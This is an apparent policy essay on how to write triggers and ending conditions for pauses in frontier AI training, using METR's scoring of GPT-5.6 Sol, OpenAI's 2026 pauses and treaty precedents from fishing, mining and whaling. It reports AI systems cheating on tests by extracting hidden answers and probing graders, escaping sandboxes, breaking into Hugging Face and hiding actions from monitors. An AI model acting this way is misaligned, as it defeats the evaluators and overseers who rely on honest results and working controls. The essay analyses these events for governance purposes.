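METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a capability trigger can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. A model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a person ten hours.

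METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used for grading.

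The same behaviour can produce very different results depending on how testers score cheating. Suppose a test includes ten long tasks, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30 per cent of the tasks, so its 50% horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70 per cent, so its horizon must be longer. If the testers discard the four attempts that involved cheating, it succeeds on three out of six, so its horizon is about the length of these tasks.

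METR's three estimates for Sol were much further apart. The last column applies a hypothetical rule that training must pause when the estimate exceeds 40 hours, a full working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Training continues |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Training pauses |
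| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Training pauses |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR warned that none of the figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

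The wide intervals would cause another problem even if everyone accepted the same scoring. With the cheating attempts left out, the estimate of 71 hours is above the 40-hour trigger, but the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. Training would therefore continue if the treaty required strong evidence that the horizon exceeded 40 hours before a pause, but it would stop if the treaty required strong evidence that the horizon did not exceed 40 hours before training could go on. Under METR's usual scoring, the upper end of the interval is exactly 40 hours.

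Drafters could respond by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, but this safety margin only helps if the measurement is already fairly good. Suppose they believed that a 40-hour horizon was dangerous and wanted to be fairly sure of stopping before it. Under METR's usual scoring, the top of the interval is about three and a half times the estimate, so they would set the trigger at about 11 hours. With the cheating attempts left out, the top is about 160 times the estimate, so they would have to set it at 15 minutes, which far weaker models would set off.

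Agreeing in advance on how to score cheating would at least prevent an argument after the result arrives, but none of the choices is neutral. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know what work a model can do properly. In a pause agreement, though, a model that cheats more would score lower and stay further from the trigger, even though breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a skill that people worry about. Counting cheating as success includes that skill, but may treat a trick that works only in a badly built test as general ability.

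METR still judged, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond existing models in software and research. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published for the model's launch on 9 July, placed Sol below even the lower "High" level for self-improvement.

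So an evaluator's judgment gave an answer where the measured trigger would have failed, but it is less clear whether rivals would accept that answer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI did not use its review to change any conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

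### What set off the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided one workload at a time what else could resume.

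On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The evidence was preliminary, but because OpenAI could not rule the danger out, it imposed its strictest security on work with Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. On 18 August, OpenAI had not yet moved a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems.

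Because of both concerns, the company also paused *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour.

OpenAI itself decided when to begin and end all of these pauses. The requirements for individual workloads concerned isolation from the internet, security testing and monitoring. An engineer can inspect those, which makes them more useful than a bare promise of safety, but they describe the environment a model runs in much better than the model itself. The Preparedness Framework had triggered some of the restrictions, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it at the time. A binding agreement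 could not leave one party free to change the conditions that trigger its own pause.

OpenAI's new monitoring included a much faster trigger. Automated systems watch for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and page staff if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule settles in advance what happens when people remain unsure, which many larger triggers leave open. It works partly because interrupting one run is much less disruptive than pausing a whole industry. However, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it watches.

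Another incident set off a broader pause in September. By then, OpenAI was training its most advanced models in an "offline world" of saved web pages. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that on 20 September a model had exploited a mistake in the system that translates internet names into addresses to escape. OpenAI paused frontier training and had teams of its own AI agents attack the research environment. The agents discovered unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines (the software that isolates each task) and hidden channels for communicating with one another.

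OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, once it had repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The agents' search was limited, and a better attacker might find more. The result also does not show whether the models had become any less inclined to escape.

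The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported flaws from a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these flaws to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not say what those would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

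These cases also show that an incident trigger leaves the company a lot of choice. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it had publicly tied training pauses to only two incidents and the finding on Astra. It may have had good reasons for treating those as the serious ones, but no published threshold separated them from the rest.

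Anthropic says it paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in August. On 30 November it announced a delay of at least six weeks to *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, to give itself time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Amodei, no security incident or specific concern prompted the delay. With no trigger to dispute, it worked as a dated pause and started without an argument over evidence. Anthropic alone will decide whether to extend it.

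A company that pauses alone also loses ground to competitors that continue. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom reports that OpenAI also complained of having to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

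### Amodei's evaluators and checkpoints

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. He also called for governments and industry to coordinate and for countries to cooperate on AI safety. The essay won support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from Elon Musk, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

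Embedded evaluators would address METR's complaint that outsiders can't tell from a pre-release test whether a model is hiding something. They could read records of what a model did in ordinary use, talk to the people who trained it and see incidents that the company might play down. METR has done something similar at Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. WPXI notes that Anthropic invited METR. A company can decline to invite anyone, which is one reason Amodei now wants the law to require such access.

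His November essay added checkpoints. A company would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Authorities could block a release that posed unacceptable risks, so the evaluators' findings could have consequences that CAISI's findings would not have under the framework discussed earlier. When a company built a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait.

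The waiting period avoids part of the measurement problem. It ends after a set number of days, so nobody has to prove that the model is safe. To start it, the parties only have to compare a new model with an old one, but that comparison is still a capability measurement, and the result can depend on the scoring. If Sol's predecessor had a horizon of ten hours, Sol would have been barely better under one scoring and at least 27 times better under another. The period also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, and a regulator who found something alarming on day 89 would need a separate power to extend it.

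Some critics have objected that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards. This worry is reasonable when the head of a leading company proposes the rules, particularly if firms help write the tests that their smaller rivals must pass. It is a stronger argument against letting companies set the thresholds than against using evaluators, who would constrain the large firms first. A harder problem for the evaluators is that two of them could read the same records and still disagree about whether training should stop, because access to the records does not give them a standard for deciding.

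### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

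Requiring a safety case makes failure to rule out a danger a routine trigger for a pause. The training run waits until the developer has argued that it is safe, and stops again if the argument fails. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of OpenAI's procedure. The case must cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone else then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply. The reviewers are senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

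After approval, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan for pausing every affected run. After the September pause, OpenAI also made large-scale attacks by its own agents part of the evidence for each safety case.

The individual veto is the best feature of this design because disagreement among the reviewers stops the run. A majority vote would let the run continue over the objections of the head of safety. But all the reviewers work for a company that loses money and time when training stops. OpenAI's procedure gives internal oversight bodies access to the cases, and the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions about whether models can advance. A competitor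 asked to stop on the same terms would want an outside reviewer.

OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, and it calls them an "aspirational north star". This is a serious limitation for a rule about training, since developers would often have to argue from models they have already built to one that may behave differently. Much of the evidence would also come from tests with the weaknesses described above, and a well-organised argument based on poor measurements may look more certain than it is.

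The guidelines cover only the reinforcement-learning stage, as The Indian Express notes, so they would not have applied to the pretraining that Anthropic postponed or to a company's use of a finished model. OpenAI's November policy extends safety reviews to internal and public deployment. Its industry-wide proposal begins with whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments might have.

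## Writing the conditions for ending the pause

OpenAI restarted training in October because it had decided that its repairs were good enough. Rivals who have paused together can't each decide for themselves when to restart, since each would be tempted to judge itself ready first. They have to write down at the start what will end the pause, or who will decide. They probably know less about the danger then than they ever will again, and a condition that sounds reasonable may turn out to be untestable.

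### Six kinds of ending

A *fixed term* ends the pause after a set time, such as five years, so the parties need only a calendar to tell when they may start again. This fails if the term is the wrong length for dealing with the danger, which nobody can know when they sign. Finke adds that AI developers who are confident the pause will lapse can spend the time preparing to expand. For example, a company could stockpile chips and begin a much larger training run on the first legal day than it would have attempted without a pause. The parties might then have to restrict preparations as well, which makes the agreement harder to enforce.

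A *fixed term with review* means the parties meet before the end date and decide whether to extend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries used that extension in 2021, so they could not extend the treaty again when it expired in 2026. A review doesn't formally need a safety metric, but without one the parties will argue at the review about whatever the metric would have settled. As Finke points out, a fixed date also means that everyone with a stake in the decision knows when to lobby.

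The parties can instead agree to end the pause by a vote. Each government then applies whatever measure of safety it likes, and the parties only have to count the votes. The result depends heavily on the majority required. If six out of ten governments think an activity is safe enough, it restarts under a simple-majority rule but stays paused under a two-thirds rule, even though the evidence is the same. A high threshold can keep a pause in place indefinitely, as with commercial whaling, which needs three-quarters of the votes to resume. But a low one lets governments that would profit from the activity outvote those that would suffer from an accident.

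An *expert finding* requires the most measurement, because the experts need a method as well as an opinion. Finke considers asking a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A sensible rule would end the agreement once it no longer reduced that chance by much. Finke's condition, as printed, is reversed and would end the agreement when it was helping most. Governments might still reject the estimate. One might worry more about mass unemployment than about AI escaping human control, and another might tolerate more risk than the council does.

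Narrower questions are easier to answer. The council could publish a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and end the pause when researchers have solved them. But it is hard to choose problems whose solution would make AI safe. Finke discusses tests of a system designed to stop an AI model from producing harmful output. Hired testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and although many got some harmful answers, none got them on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have ended the pause before the public challenge revealed the system's weakness.

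Parties who can't agree on a condition may promise to write a *condition specified later*. They don't need a way to measure safety when they sign, but they depend heavily on having one later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 worked somewhat like this. Its members committed to research on the ozone layer, and two years later they agreed on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol. But the convention imposed no binding cuts, so nobody was waiting for permission to resume. In a pause, the parties would negotiate the missing condition after learning who was ahead and who would gain from restarting. Drafters at the outset know less about this, so they can more easily be fair.

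The last option is *no stated end*, which requires no safety metric. Its drawback is that the restrictions may outlast the danger. However, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is unrelated to the ozone convention, allows the parties to end the pause at any time if they all consent.

### Driftnets and the burden of proof

All six options leave open what happens when people can't tell whether the activity is safe. A default rule settles this for the pause as a whole, and the *burden of proof* determines which side has to produce evidence to change the default. Together they can make a pause workable without a safety metric, because everybody knows in advance which side prevails if the evidence is inconclusive.

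In 1989 more than a thousand vessels were fishing the high seas with driftnets, walls of netting that could stretch for over 48 kilometres. The nets also entangled seabirds, marine mammals and unwanted fish, and there was no agreed figure for how much of this bycatch the oceans could withstand. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989) recommended moratoria on all large-scale driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992. A region could avoid the moratorium, or lift it later, if governments there took effective conservation measures to prevent "unacceptable impact", based on "statistically sound analysis" made jointly by the concerned parties.

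The resolution gives no number for "unacceptable", and statisticians could argue for years about what counts as "sound". The clause was still usable, since driftnet fishing could not go ahead without a joint analysis. A government with a driftnet fleet could not win an exemption by commissioning its own study, because the analysis had to be made "jointly" with other countries that had an interest in the region's fish. This requirement also let those countries obstruct. One that opposed driftnets on principle could keep the ban in place by finding fault with every analysis.

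Governments also usefully scheduled the data review before the pause. They asked for it by 30 June 1991, a year before the moratoria were due, while boats were still fishing and scientists could record what the nets caught. Researchers collected data jointly in the North Pacific, reviewed it at a meeting in Sidney, Canada, in June 1991, and presented it in Tokyo that November. The geologists in the drilling example had no such data because their pause came first. Reviewing data before pausing suits only dangers that people can tolerate for another year or two.

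The second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), shows how the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof. Some governments had reviewed the evidence and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact" of a kind that threatened conservation. Because driftnets' defenders had not ruled out such harm, the General Assembly could act without proof that driftnets were ruining fish stocks. The resolution asked governments to halve driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and to have a complete global moratorium on the high seas by the end of that year, six months later than the original date.

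The standard had also become stricter. In 1989 driftnet fishing could continue if conservation measures prevented unacceptable harm. Two years later, the General Assembly noted that the evidence had not shown that the harm could be "fully prevented". Few fishing methods would pass that test. If the text sets no numerical threshold, the side that benefits from the default can ask for more proof each time. A fishing company might reasonably object that the requirements keep changing, and an AI company would make the same objection.

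The 1991 resolution has no clause for lifting the moratorium, but it calls on governments to implement the 1989 resolution, which has one. Governments were still reaffirming the moratorium in November 1998, in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 53/33 on Large-scale Pelagic Drift-net Fishing*. The default rule does not fully explain this. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, and *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing*, a 1993 law review note, argues that diplomatic pressure and public campaigns were also critical.

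### The central Arctic Ocean

Nine countries and the European Union agreed in 2018 to keep their commercial fishing fleets out of the high seas around the North Pole. There had never been a large-scale fisheries assessment there, according to ArcticToday's *Negotiators reach deal to ban commercial fishing in international Arctic waters*, so nobody knew how many fish it was safe to catch. The agreement took effect on 25 June 2021, and the ban lasts until there is enough scientific information to judge whether a fishery would be sustainable, according to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*.

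The agreement includes a joint programme of research and monitoring. The official text, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, defines *exploratory fishing* separately from commercial fishing, as fishing that contributes data on whether a future fishery would be feasible and sustainable. This distinction matters for any pause that depends on new evidence. Banning all fishing would have made some of that evidence much harder to get.

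The agreement's first term is sixteen years and runs to June 2037. Until then, the default favours the pause, and governments that want to fish have to wait for the science. After that, as European Sources explains, the agreement renews automatically every five years unless a party objects. Any one of the ten parties can then end it by objecting, whatever the science shows and even if the other nine want to continue. A fishing company that expects its own government to object can treat the pause as a fixed term.

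Automatic renewal can work very differently depending on who can stop it. The Arctic parties had an easy case because no commercial fleet was fishing in those waters. If a valuable industry were waiting to restart, a party would probably object to renewal at the first opportunity.

### Two kinds of mining without rules

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although people often write that it expires in 2048. The ban comes from the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which governments signed in Madrid in 1991 and which took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The 2048 date comes from a fifty-year period in Article 25, which only concerns how the parties can change the ban.

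Until January 2048, amending the protocol requires the agreement of all the *consultative parties*, the states with a vote in Antarctic affairs. After that, any consultative party can call a review conference. An amendment proposed there needs a majority of the parties, including three-quarters (at least 20) of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. It takes effect only after three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of those states, so any one of the 26 can block an amendment both before and after 2048.

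Article 25 also keeps the ban on Antarctic mining in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way of determining whether any mining would be acceptable and on what terms. The drafters required the parties to create a system that could supply a safety metric, instead of writing one themselves. This condition is hard to meet. Governments had already negotiated such a regime in 1988, but Australia and France turned against it and it never took effect.

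The United States wanted a way out if the process stalled, and the protocol provides a narrow one. If a review conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. Even if a conference adopted an amendment in 2048, no party could leave by this route until about 2053. At least 20 of the original 26 must first have supported the amendment, so the clause helps a large majority blocked by a few holdouts but not a country acting alone.

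The deep seabed outside national waters also lacks a finished set of mining rules, but there the default is to let applications proceed. The International Seabed Authority controls mining in this area under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A 1994 agreement on implementing the convention includes what lawyers call the *two-year rule*. When a company intends to apply to mine, the state sponsoring it can ask the Authority's council to finish the regulations within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application using the convention and whatever provisional rules exist.

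Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked the rule in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. The council responded that nobody should mine commercially until the regulations were in place, and lawyers disagreed about whether it could refuse an application or only examine it first. The regulations were still unfinished when the council's July 2025 session closed. By then The Metals Company had applied to the United States, which is not a party to the convention, for permission under American law. No company had submitted an application to the council that would have forced it to decide what the two-year rule meant.

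Antarctica stays closed to mining while there are no rules for it, but the lack of rules for the seabed may help a company start mining there. One argument for the seabed approach is that it stops governments from blocking an activity forever by never finishing the regulations. But if the danger is real, it puts pressure on the wrong people, because negotiators who want careful environmental standards have to hurry while those who want weak ones can wait. The dispute over "consider and provisionally approve" also shows that a default rule has to be very clear, since the parties will first read it closely when they are already in conflict.

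### How Finke grades the options for AI

Finke compares ways of relaxing a compute cap that the NATO countries and China have agreed to. None of the treaties surveyed sets a condition for ending the whole treaty, so the study starts with what governments would want from such a condition. It should be *accurate*, tracking whether the risks have really fallen even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper and opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. It should be *verifiable*, so that everyone can tell when it has been met. It should preserve *sovereignty*, mainly by leaving governments a way out. Governments will also trust it more if it has a successful *precedent*.

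Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI. Less frightened governments would care relatively more about sovereignty and proof.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
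|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Condition specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

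These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The high verifiability rating for incidents seems too generous, because Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system, its user or its manufacturer. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors. A year without incidents under a cap is also weak evidence about the safety of the larger models that would follow once the cap rose.

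Waiting for a global AI project has a different flaw. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the cap could rise, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Only "progress in preparedness" gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke uses the term to cover both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. But Finke calls measuring it an open problem and recommends no specific test, so even the best option in the table requires the missing safety metric.

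Finke's recommendation avoids this by postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

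There are good reasons to wait, since researchers would learn how safety work progresses under a cap and experts might come to agree on more than they do now. Finke suggests first surveying AI experts in the United States and China, but expects mostly contradictory answers at present. The table can't yet show whether the recommended option would be accurate or verifiable, because the condition to be graded does not exist.

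### What happens in year seven

Finke does not provide for the case where the parties reach year five without agreed conditions, extend for two years, and still disagree in year seven. The recommendation starts from an agreement that ends after five years, so the agreement presumably lapses. The parties would then resume unrestricted training because they had failed to agree on whether it was safe. This could happen as early as year five, since the extension also needs agreement and a party that wanted to restart could refuse it.

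The effect on the negotiations would begin much earlier. Of three countries negotiating, one might agree to relax the cap only after ten years of successful safety research, another might accept a demanding set of tests, and the third might want to restart immediately. If deadlock ends the pause, the third country can get what it wants by rejecting every draft. The other two could get it to sign only by offering conditions so weak that they would barely constrain it. If deadlock continues the pause, the most cautious country has the same power, and the others have to satisfy it or wait.

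Finke argues that requiring the parties to agree on the conditions, instead of letting the new organisation set them alone, would prevent conditions that were too lax or too strict. If the pause lapsed by default when they failed to agree, this requirement would prevent only conditions that were too strict. The organisation's scientific work could be excellent and still make little difference, because one side would have no reason to accept the result.

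Finke suggests that agreement among a subset of the parties could be enough to move to the next phase. That would prevent a small holdout from blocking the move. It would be less useful against the United States or China, since either could withdraw after losing a vote, and a cap that did not bind both countries would not restrain frontier AI for long.

AI could also keep advancing if the pause continued by default. If training efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after seven years what would have taken 3⁷ = 2,187 times as much computation at the start, or about 2.2×10²⁷ FLOP. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but the cap would still likely become less restrictive. If the drafters want to prevent AI from becoming more dangerous during a deadlock, they need a cap that falls on a schedule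 unless the parties vote to stop the reductions, and they have to agree on the schedule before anyone signs.

A default between the two might produce better bargaining. For example, the cap could rise by a small fixed step each year after year seven until the parties adopted conditions. Cautious countries would then lose a little by refusing every proposal, and impatient ones would gain less by refusing than under a full lapse. The steps would have to be very small, because even doubling the cap each year, combined with threefold annual gains in efficiency, would make the largest legal run six times as effective every year.

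Another possibility is *final-offer arbitration*, which some employers and unions use to settle pay disputes. Each side submits a complete set of conditions, and a panel must choose one without changing it. An extreme proposal is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to move towards the middle. The panel would still lack a safety metric, so it would have to pick the draft it found more convincing, which might not be the correct one. It seems doubtful that Washington or Beijing would let a panel make that choice about a technology that both regard as central to their security.

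### Who would certify that AI is safe

Scher and colleagues want a much longer halt, under an agreement that could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their possible conditions for lifting the halt include a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment or to the concentration of power.

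None of these conditions appears in the articles of the draft treaty, which would have unlimited duration. The United States and China, as the initial members of its Executive Council, could amend the treaty by consensus, so those two governments would certify that AI was safe enough. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It should work if only one of the two wants to end the pause, but if both do, they could agree to resume for commercial or military reasons without any finding on safety. The other parties, who would face the same danger, could attend the review conferences but could not stop the two governments from resuming.

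An earlier version of the treaty spreads this power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, creates a council of fifteen, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. Any party can block an amendment to the treaty, but the council can approve a new compute threshold by a simple majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six could approve a higher threshold that the treaty's secretariat had proposed. A large enough increase would end the pause in practice, even though any party could block a formal end to it. Drafters who want to control how the pause ends therefore also need to restrict increases to the threshold, perhaps by requiring a larger majority to raise it than to lower it.

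The proposed record of successful alignment research would cover only models below the cap and the larger ones that already existed, since researchers could study nothing else during the halt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, at a point where humanity could not recover from a failure. Several years of success with weaker models would show that researchers were competent, but not whether their methods would still work on those systems. Somebody would have to decide how far to trust the extrapolation.

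Tens of thousands of people have signed a shorter proposal from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that could not be lifted until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do this safely and keep control of it, as well as "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026) quotes the statement in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. These are minimum conditions, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both were met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

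The statement does not specify who would certify that either condition had been met. A short public appeal can leave that out, but a treaty that borrowed the wording would need to include it. Surveys can measure scientific consensus, but the result depends on which scientists are asked and what the question is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62 per cent presumably put the chance lower. If the treaty required most experts to think the risk was under 10 per cent, the condition would already have been met in 2023, which the signatories surely did not intend. If it required nine in ten experts to put the risk below one in a thousand, a determined minority could keep the prohibition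 in force for decades.

Public buy-in is easier to measure but no easier to define. The institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Pollsters could repeat the question every year. But a global treaty would need a rule for what to do if most Americans approved and most Indians did not, and for countries where people can't safely tell a pollster what they think.

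## Producing the missing safety assessment during the pause

Scientific consensus can end a pause only if somebody does the science while the pause lasts. Several past pauses were supposed to allow time for this. Members of one treaty stopped commercial whaling, and members of another stopped dumping radioactive waste at sea, while experts assessed the risks. Researchers agreed among themselves to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and the American government paused funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

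The results give little reason to expect an assessment to settle whether a pause should end. Whaling experts produced a safety metric, but the treaty's members kept catch limits at zero. Experts on radioactive waste found no significant harm, but governments made that pause permanent. Biologists restarted recombinant DNA research before anyone had measured its risk.

### Commercial whaling

Fifteen whaling nations signed a convention in 1946 that created the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits by a three-quarters vote. Herzog and Parson recount that through the 1960s the commission ignored its Scientific Committee and set catch limits too high for whale populations to sustain. Countries without whaling fleets joined during the 1970s, many of them worried about extinction, and by 1982 they had the votes to stop the hunt. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions (Caron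 1995, *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*). Abstentions don't count, so the proposal needed 24 votes.

The decision became paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which contains the convention's binding rules on hunting. It set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 open-sea season and the 1986 coastal season. By 1990, the commission had to carry out a "comprehensive assessment of the effects of this decision on whale stocks" and "consider" other limits.

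This was a poor question because whales breed slowly, so a few years without hunting would have had little detectable effect. Even a perfect answer would not have shown how many whales it was safe to kill. The members also promised only to consider new limits, whatever the assessment found.

The Scientific Committee took on the more useful question of how to set a safe catch without knowing exactly how many whales there are. It reported in 1990 that hunters could take some stocks sustainably under quotas. In 1992, after about eight years of work, it completed the *Revised Management Procedure*, a method for calculating catch limits. Japan and Iceland had proposed one formula, and the committee insisted on also considering an alternative from non-whaling countries, according to a report that Caron cites.

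The central rule is short. Let P be the number of whales in a stock, D that number as a share of the population before whaling began, and μ a measure of how quickly the stock replaces itself. The yearly catch limit is

3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P,

or zero if D is 0.54 or less. Suppose a stock has 50,000 whales and μ is 0.02. If the stock is at 80 per cent of its original size, hunters may take 780 whales a year. At 60 per cent they may take 180, and at 54 per cent or below they may take none.

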